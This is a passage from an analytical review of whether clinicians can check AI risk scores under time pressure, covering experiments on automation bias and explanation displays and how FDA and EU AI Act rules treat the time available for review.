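Researchers also describe the same evidence differently. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment on screening luggage X-rays as a case where time pressure reduced reliance, while Salatino and colleagues emphasize that its participants accepted many incorrect recommendations. Both may be right, since people can rely on a system less and still miss many of its errors. The evidence that time pressure increases reliance is reasonably good when people see the advice before committing to an answer, but not when they have already committed to one. *Offloading Score* (2026), which tests a measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools, therefore overstates this evidence by calling it "robust."

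### Show the score at once, or ask for an estimate first?

A risk display could show the score immediately or first ask the clinician to estimate the risk. In the timed puzzles, answering first took 17 seconds longer in the first experiment and 14 in the second. On the hypothetical unit with 24 flagged scores a day, the same delay would add about 6 or 7 minutes a day. If each check normally takes 30 seconds, the total time spent checking would rise by about half.

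The delay may be smaller when nobody is hurrying. It was 3 seconds in the second puzzle experiment, and Swaroop and colleagues note that *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of X-ray interpretation, found no difference in time between the two orders. A unit could therefore ask for estimates during quieter routine reviews with little delay. It could show scores at once when time is short, but that is when people are most likely to overrely on them.

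The choice of when to show the score also depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Showing it at once is defensible when the next step does little harm and delay is dangerous, such as preparing equipment for a possible intubation. Asking for the clinician's own judgment first is easier to justify before a risky step, such as taking an unstable patient to a scanner, if the lead time allows it. If spending 14 seconds on that judgment avoids an unnecessary scan, the unit saves far more time than it spent.

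Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's has its own risks. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, its answer appeared beside the photographs. In another, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Overall accuracy was similar in these two conditions.

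Participants who had answered correctly kept their answer 84% of the time when they then saw wrong AI advice. But those who had answered wrongly still kept their answer 41% of the time when the AI was right, which on a ward would mean rejecting a correct warning. Participants were also never prompted to reconsider when they made the same mistake as the AI. Counting these shared mistakes, they agreed with a wrong AI answer in 2.8% of cases when they answered first and 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. A display that appears only when the clinician and the model disagree would have the same weakness, because it would not prompt a second look if both wrongly rated a sedated patient as low risk.

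Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying AI advice in high-risk settings such as healthcare, where some skepticism is useful, and showing it at once where saving time matters more. Acute care is high-risk and short of time, so it remains unclear from their suggestion whether to delay advice there.

An estimate made after an alarm is not independent, because the clinician already knows that the score is high. Staff would therefore have to record their estimates before any alarm, for instance during the morning round. At 14 seconds per patient, this would take about 3 minutes for a 12-bed unit. If an alarm sounded later, the display could immediately show the score beside the team's earlier estimate and the time it was recorded. None of the studies above tested this arrangement. It would probably work best for patients whom staff can examine, because they have little to base an estimate on when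 a patient at risk of delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) is sedated.

### How closely these tasks resemble a bedside decision

The pathology task resembles a risk score in one way, since experts had to estimate a percentage and the AI gave its own estimate. The puzzles are closer to choosing a treatment. In both tasks, participants could detect a wrong answer using what was on the screen, by looking at the cells again or working through the rules. But a clinician may need a fact that isn't on the screen, such as a drug dose or an examination result, and extra time then helps only if they use it to find that fact.

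Clinicians often have an opinion before they see the score. A nurse who has spent six hours with a patient already has one, and may need time to accept a surprising warning. A physician who opens the score in another room may start from the model's number. The same display could therefore lead the physician to rely on the score too much and the nurse to rely on it too little.

The time pressure also differed from that in practice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many samples, not because each one has a countdown. Their study also left out the patient's clinical background, which may have made participants less careful than at work. On a ward, staff can postpone a check or ask a colleague, but other patients may interrupt them halfway through.

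Neither experiment reproduced the stress of an emergency. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, who described tunnel vision under stress and falling back on their training. The paper cites a simulated heart emergency in which stressed paramedics still completed well-practiced checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. This suggests that in an emergency, staff would be more likely to complete a short, fixed check they have rehearsed than one they have to work out each time.

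Reliance may also change as staff get used to a model. They might come to trust it too much, tire of its alarms or learn when it tends to be wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. The puzzle solvers quickly formed a habit of hurrying, which continued after the timers disappeared. Staff on a busy unit might likewise keep checking scores hastily on a quiet night. To investigate this, a hospital could give clinicians randomly chosen start dates for access to the scores, as Wang and Baiocchi propose, and compare new users with colleagues who have had the scores for months.

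## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong scores

Clinicians check risk scores well when they reject wrong scores, accept correct ones, and do so while there is still time to act. An explanation display is worth showing if it helps them do this better than they would with the score alone.

To test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong scores, researchers need to know which scores are wrong. This is harder to establish for a risk score than for a diagnosis. If a patient with a 30% risk stays well, the score may still have been right, since seven in ten such patients should stay well. One solution is to put a deliberate error in the input data, such as a blood result from the wrong day. The score counts as wrong if correcting the error would change the score enough to change the decision.

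### Measuring a check with 100 scores

The earlier invented case of two displays, with 20 wrong scores out of 100, can serve as a hypothetical test of several measures.

| Measure | Fast display | Slower display |
|---|---|---|
| Time per score | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Total time | 17 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Wrong scores rejected | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct scores rejected | 1 of 80 (1%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
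| Accepted scores that are wrong | 18 of 97 (19%) | 8 of 83 (10%) |
| Right decisions overall | 81 | 87 |

The total number of right decisions hides most of the difference between the displays. Someone who accepted all 100 scores without looking would be right 80 times, one fewer than with the fast display. The number of errors caught can also mislead. A clinician who rejected 60% of the scores at random would catch about 12 errors, as many as with the slower display, but would also reject about 48 correct scores. The gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct scores is more informative, because it shows how well clinicians tell them apart. It is 54 percentage points for the slower display, 9 for the fast one and zero for random rejection.

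For each extra error clinicians catch with the slower display, they spend 5 more minutes and reject 0.4 more correct scores. Leaving time aside, the slower display is better unless rejecting a correct score does more than 2.5 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The relative harm depends on whether the score is high or low, so researchers should report results for high and low scores separately.

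These counts leave out what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's output. In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) propose a classification that includes it. They applied it to the judgments of 109 physicians who assessed whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its diagnoses.

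| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Physician then changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 7% |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 55% |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 44% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 13% |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. But when the AI contradicted them, they deferred to it almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. About half of the AI's errors were ones the physician had also made, and physicians seldom corrected those. Explanations helped only slightly. When the AI was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, physicians kept the wrong answer in 170 of the 359 cases when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation.

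The 15 most accurate physicians made more errors with the AI, 38 in 205 cases compared with 26 without it. Some of that increase may be an artifact, because the researchers appear to have selected this group using the same first answers that produced the count of 26, and top results are partly luck.

### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Researchers at Imperial College London tested how intensive care physicians respond to dangerous AI advice. The system recommended treatments rather than showing risk scores, so the results apply only indirectly to a risk display. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the full experiment, in which 38 physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

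For each patient, the physician first prescribed fluids and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations:

- how much better the system rated these doses than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation.

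The researchers invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. After seeing a recommendation, physicians could change their own prescription. They also said whether they would stop it if it were about to take effect automatically.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the recommendation. Asking would protect the patient only if a colleague could answer in time.

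At these rates, the physicians would catch about 17 of the 20 wrong scores in the hypothetical test but reject 23 of the 80 correct ones. Their gap of 54 points is the same as the slower display's, but they would reject far more correct scores. But stopping a safe dose wasn't necessarily a mistake. The physicians' own prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so some may have objected to an acceptable dose because they would have chosen a different one.

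Advice can influence physicians even when they reject it, so a study that counted only rejections would miss some of its effect. Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of the trials. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from usual practice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

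### What the physicians looked at

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. They counted fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also did not look back at the monitor or the chart significantly more after unsafe advice.

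So the physicians noticed that something was wrong, but apparently did not study the explanations to find out why. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not seem to rescue decisions. This is fairly weak evidence against explanations, since 19 physicians were too few to detect a modest difference. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they contained no clue specific to the unsafe dose. Because every physician saw explanations, the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them.

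The physicians probably caught most of the errors by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had just prescribed. An extreme dose stands out without any explanation. A risk score is harder to check this way, because physicians know the usual range for noradrenaline but seldom have a percentage in mind for the risk of delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI).

The physicians still rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians looked at each explanation. The three past cases received the lowest rating, 1.4, but drew the most attention relative to their size on the screen, perhaps because of the amount of text. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps physicians check a prediction.

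Checking advice was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge may overstate how often physicians would stop bad advice. The 19 physicians also had no time pressure and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

### Subtler errors in under two minutes

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with advice that was harder to judge. In it, 228 critical care physicians in the United States chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases, taking a median of 106 seconds per case. The advice came from a real model that had performed well on past patients overall but worse on some types of complex case. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

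| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, though their lead over unaided decisions could be due to chance. They chose the recommended plan in 27% of cases, up from 8% when they worked unaided, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, such as one with a different amount of fluid. These neighboring plans were much more likely to be the best treatment than plans further away.

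The experiment compared formats of advice and did not test explanations, but it showed that people can respond to advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. A clinician who sees a risk of 80% might likewise settle on 40%, so a test of risk displays should record the clinician's final estimate as well as their decision.

### A biased model with a visible fault

Explanations had a better chance of helping in an earlier experiment, because they showed what was wrong with the model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the design. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

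Half of the participants saw the AI's predictions with a colored overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its overlay highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without overlay | Change in accuracy with overlay |
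|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline accuracy of about 73%. Healthcare Dive reports that the overlays' 2.3-point benefit with the biased models was not statistically significant, and that nearly 67% of participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased.

To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the overlay highlighted bones and not the lungs, realize that the bones indicated age, and conclude that the model had found no evidence of pneumonia. The experiment did not test a contributor chart, which could show the effect of age in words, such as "Age 84: +35 points". Such a chart would be much easier to read but might also be more convincing, because clinicians know that pneumonia is common in old age.

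Some evidence suggests that explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with overlays than with the AI's output alone, and were better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately varied whether the AI's advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a less conclusive result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when the AI also showed an overlay, and the gain from adding the overlay was too small to establish that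 it was real.

The results may be mixed because explanations help most when they point to something the clinician can verify. An overlay on a suspected lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can see whether a lesion is there. The biased model's overlay highlighted only irrelevant bones. On a risk display, the date of a blood test may therefore be more useful for checking the score than the test's Shapley value.

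### When two explanations disagree

Software can explain the same score in several ways, and the explanations may conflict even when the score is right. For example, a model might have a baseline risk of 10% and three inputs: systolic blood pressure, mean blood pressure and heart rate. The two pressures carry the same information, so either one adds 30 percentage points and having both adds no more. Heart rate adds another 10, for a score of 50%.

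| Method | Systolic pressure | Mean pressure | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +15 | +15 | +10 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Shapley values divide the 30 points equally between the two pressures. The other method removes one input at a time and records how far the score falls. Removing either pressure alone does not lower the score, because the model can still use the other. A clinician would see blood pressure at the top of the Shapley chart and only heart rate on the other chart. Both charts describe the model accurately, so the difference between them is not evidence that the score is wrong.

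Rahman and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to the 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses they interviewed. The tool predicted, up to 8 hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs would trigger an early-warning alarm. For one patient, the first explanation method listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the top contributor, but the second method did not include it among its three contributors. For another patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

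Participants generally tolerated the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said they would probably always take an alert seriously, "even if the explanation's not that great." Taking every alert seriously is sensible when staff can examine the patient. But all the alerts in the scenarios were correct, so the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help anyone catch a wrong alert. Clinicians on a ward also have to decide how much a conflict matters before they know whether the alert is accurate.

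One senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth." If a display offered two explanations, clinicians could choose the one that agreed with them and mostly ignore the other. For a quick check, it is probably better to use one explanation method consistently and group inputs that measure the same thing.

### Well-written explanations and wrong predictions

A language model can turn a list of contributors into a short narrative, which may be easier to read than a chart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such narratives improve decisions. They asked 320 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One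 group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

Explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups came from following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned that last analysis, so the finding about wrong predictions needs confirmation. Participants were also slower with extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only after the full text had appeared, so the total delay was probably longer than the measured one.

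These were not clinical decisions, and participants learned after each answer whether it was right, which clinicians seldom find out so quickly on a ward. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with language models' answers to questions. The more convincing people found the explanations, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

A narrative can also describe the risk model inaccurately. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared two ways of explaining predictions of death in intensive care. A single language model wrote concise narratives that usually gave the right direction of risk but often left out values from the patient's data. A system that divided the work into steps made more use of guidelines and patient data, but its explanations matched the Shapley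 values less closely and were less consistent about the direction of risk. A clinician who judged the explanations by their agreement with guidelines would tend to prefer the less accurate descriptions of the model.

### Four outcomes of a plausibility check

The Zurich clinicians wanted to know whether a score was clinically plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model is correct. A clinician who relies on plausibility will therefore accept wrong scores that seem plausible and reject correct scores that don't.

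| | Looks plausible | Looks implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct score** | Accepted correctly: a steadily rising breathing rate leads to a high risk of intubation | Rejected by mistake: an unfamiliar change in heart rate variability gives early warning of DCI in a patient who looks stable |
| **Wrong score** | Accepted by mistake: a low coma score leads to a high risk of death in a child whose sedation is not on the screen | Rejected correctly: asthma lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia |

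How well the check works depends on how often wrong scores look plausible. Suppose that 90% of the correct scores in the hypothetical test do. The results would then vary with the kind of error:

| Wrong scores that look plausible | Errors among plausible scores | Errors among implausible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 76 (5%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| 70% | 14 of 86 (16%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

The check works well in the first row, which might represent typing mistakes and loose sensors, which often produce strange values. The second row might represent familiar contributors that mislead for a reason not shown on the screen. There, a score that passes the check still has a 16% chance of being wrong, down from 20%, and most of the scores that the clinician rejects are correct.

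Errors of the second kind may be common in intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a review, found that the main contributors to predictions were often clinically plausible, such as age, vital signs and lactate. It warns that some, including vasopressor doses, may reflect treatment or severity of illness rather than cause the outcome. A model that relies on these inputs will often put them at the top of the chart for wrong scores as well as correct ones, so a clinician who sees them there learns little about whether a particular score is right.

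Clinicians can be persuaded by an explanation because it lists contributors they expected. In Haas and colleagues' heart failure study, a clinician approved of a Shapley chart because its most important input, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the clinician and the model are relying on the same misleading fact. In the melanoma study, physicians corrected only 13% of the errors they shared with the AI. A short check makes this problem worse, because a hurried clinician may accept a familiar contributor without looking for what explains it.

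The check can also lead clinicians to reject the most useful scores, the correct ones that would have changed a decision. Festor and colleagues call a related problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma." A system's advice may be better than usual practice on average but occasionally worse, and without context users cannot easily tell which they are seeing.

### Established knowledge as a filter

Even with only minutes to spare, clinicians have good reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar contributors to a score, because a small dataset can easily produce a relationship by chance. If developers tested 60 inputs unrelated to a condition at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about three would appear related to it. A relationship that has held up in many studies deserves more trust than one from a few hundred patients at a single hospital.

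The Imperial College experiment offers some support for relying on established knowledge to catch gross errors. Physicians who knew the usual doses stopped most of the dangerous recommendations, apparently without giving the explanations much extra attention. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, which may be acceptable when following bad advice could kill the patient.

Rejecting a risk score's warning can be dangerous. A clinician who doubts that creatinine should raise a patient's score for delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) has reason to give the score less weight, but the patient may still be at risk. If the patient is awake, staff can repeat the neurological examination before dismissing the score. If the patient is sedated, evidence that the model's high scores have been reliable in similar patients would be more useful than debating creatinine's role.

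Established knowledge is much less helpful for catching a score that is wrongly low, because a low score looks plausible when the patient appears stable. A unit can reduce the risk of missing such an error by keeping its scheduled examinations and scans even when the score is low.

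## How US and EU rules treat the time to check

The time clinicians have to check a score can affect how regulators treat the software that produces it. In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from medical-device rules if the professional using it can review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers such a review unlikely when the decision is urgent. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how much time a person should have for it.

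### The US exemption and independent review

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
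3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

An explanation display is one way to meet the independent-review condition. The law does not mention urgency, but the FDA's guidance does. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a January 6 version, says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the condition, because the user is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

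It is unclear how strict this rule is. That passage excludes all time-critical software, but a later one lists urgency and the level of automation as factors the agency considers. At a March 2026 town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that an alert may qualify for the exemption, depending on whether the clinician has enough time to consider its basis. A display that makes the basis quicker to review might therefore help a borderline product qualify, although the FDA has not said so. The guidance is not binding, so developers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

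### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The previous guidance dates from September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) contains its text, despite the title. The FDA set out the time limit mainly under the third condition, reasoning that software for urgent decisions directs clinicians to act instead of supporting their judgment. The fourth condition, on independent review, already included the sentence about insufficient time. In 2026 the agency dropped urgency from its interpretation of the third condition and kept it under the fourth.

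BioWorld reported in 2022 that the attorney Brad Thompson objected to the time limit because the law contained no such restriction. The 2026 text partly addresses this objection. The limit was hard to justify under the third condition, since urgent advice is still advice, but reviewing the basis for a recommendation does take time. The 2026 text changes little in practice, because software that fails any one condition loses the exemption. The law firm Covington concluded that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed.

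Another change, in how the FDA treats single outputs, matters more for risk scores. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which failed the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, a single output still fails that condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy. The policy does not cover an urgent score that also fails the independent-review condition.

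Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) agree in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. But they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them.

### Three pairs of examples

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA would oversee the software as a device |
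|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain due to trauma or another emergency |

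The cardiovascular pair is the clearest because only the time frame differs. At the town hall, an FDA official said the 24-hour version fails the independent-review condition because the clinician does not have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction. The official added that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail.

The two transplant examples differ in data and purpose as well as time frame. Software could fail the first condition just because it uses near real-time measurements, so these examples do not show that a short time frame is enough to make software a device.

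### Applying the reasoning to a 48-hour DCI score

The FDA has not ruled on the Zurich model for delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI), and Switzerland is outside both US and EU jurisdiction. The analysis below applies the FDA's reasoning to a similar product for the US market.

Such a score would probably fail the independent-review condition if it worked as an alarm. Its 48-hour window is twice as long as the one in the cardiovascular example, but DCI may begin early in those 48 hours. The Zurich physician wanted to decide on an emergency scan within minutes of seeing a high score. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional.

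A version of the DCI score without an alarm would have a better case for not being a device, especially if staff looked at it only during the morning round to plan which patients to scan the next day. At the town hall, the FDA said that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care or for intensive care patients. But the agency treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalization from daily measurements as time-critical, so the DCI score might still count as a device even without an alarm.

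The score's inputs could also disqualify it from the exemption. Individual laboratory results count as medical information, and one of the FDA's examples of exempt software interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel to suggest intravenous fluids, provided that it also meets the independent-review condition. In contrast, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text, includes a device example that analyzes repeated blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours. The FDA considers those results a pattern, so the software fails the first condition. It is unclear which example a DCI model based on repeated blood tests resembles more. The newest Zurich version analyzes heart rate variability from continuous recordings, so it would almost certainly fail the first condition and be a device no matter how much time clinicians had to check it.

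### No defined length for "time-critical"

During a webinar transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could lengthen the prediction window until it exceeded the time a clinician needs to reach a decision. He also asked for a specific cutoff in hours or days. An FDA official replied that there is no single cutoff, because it depends on the condition, the place in the health system and other factors.

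Covington criticized the FDA for leaving "time critical" undefined in its 2026 guidance, and Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear which prediction time frames would require review. A developer with a 48-hour or 72-hour score cannot tell from the guidance alone whether it would need review, though the FDA invites developers to ask about particular products.

A fixed number would be clearer but could be badly wrong for some conditions. Lengthening the prediction window doesn't give clinicians more time to check a score when the event comes early. If onsets were evenly spread, extending the window from 48 hours to seven days would cut the share of delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) cases that begin in the first six hours from 1 in 8 to 1 in 28, but those patients would need help just as quickly.

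A more useful rule would compare the time a check takes with the time available for it. The FDA implies this comparison in its guidance, where its reasoning depends on whether users have "sufficient time," but it does not ask developers to measure either time. A developer could time clinicians using the display and estimate the available time from past patients. Users who usually have an hour might still sometimes have only five minutes, and the FDA would have to decide how many such cases are acceptable.

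### What it means to be a device

Software classed as a device is still allowed, but it must meet device requirements, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. In the 2022 webinar, an FDA official said developers may either adjust a product to fit the exemption or work with the agency to validate it and get it authorized.

Outside review is clearly useful for an urgent score because a reviewer can examine the validation evidence that clinicians have no time to look into. It also makes the route to market longer and more expensive. Developers may be tempted to avoid review by removing an alarm or describing the intended use as routine planning. If staff still used the score in emergencies, they would have the same few minutes to check it, but without the benefit of outside review.

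### What the FDA recommends for the display

For software that seeks the exemption, the FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making more detail available as appropriate, to avoid overloading the user. The Zurich designers chose the same layered approach. The software or its labeling should also identify the inputs in plain language, and the output should show which values are missing, corrupted or unexpected, such as an unrecorded coma score.

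One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and average daily steps. It compares each patient with similar people and warns about days with missing data or highly variable readings. Both features would also suit an intensive care display.

A list of contributing variables would not be enough for the exemption. Innolitics's transcript of the current guidance includes an example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its users have enough time, but it fails the independent-review condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about the data used to develop and test it, and does not show which variables most influenced its recommendations. A list of contributing variables would fix only the last problem. Clinicians could learn about the development data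 in their training, since few would read about it during an alarm.

The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA official at the town hall said the agency has no specific advice on what such a test should contain, but it may ask for results if a product's status is in doubt. A test could therefore show that clinicians find and understand the information without showing that they reject wrong scores.

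All this advice is about qualifying for the exemption. The guidance does not cover the requirements for software that is a device, so its display recommendations are for products whose users have time to read the display. Designers of urgent displays can still use these recommendations, but following them will not make an urgent score exempt.

### Transparency and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems regardless of how quickly their users must act. Medical-device software is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it.

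Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations using it, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

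As adopted in 2024, neither article mentions checking time. A developer does not have to measure how long a check takes or show that users will have that long. A display could have a clear override button but leave the clinician too little time to decide whether to use it. It is reasonable to argue that oversight is not effective if a clinician has no time for it, especially since Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks and context of use, but a regulator or court might not accept that interpretation.

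These duties do not yet apply to medical-device software. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must comply sooner, by December 2, 2027. The Act also lists emergency patient triage among these systems, so some emergency department scores may have to meet the earlier deadline.

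The trade association MedTech Europe notes that the political agreement on the amendment left medical technologies subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical devices. How Articles 13 and 14 will apply to a bedside risk score in 2028 may depend on the outcome of that proposal.
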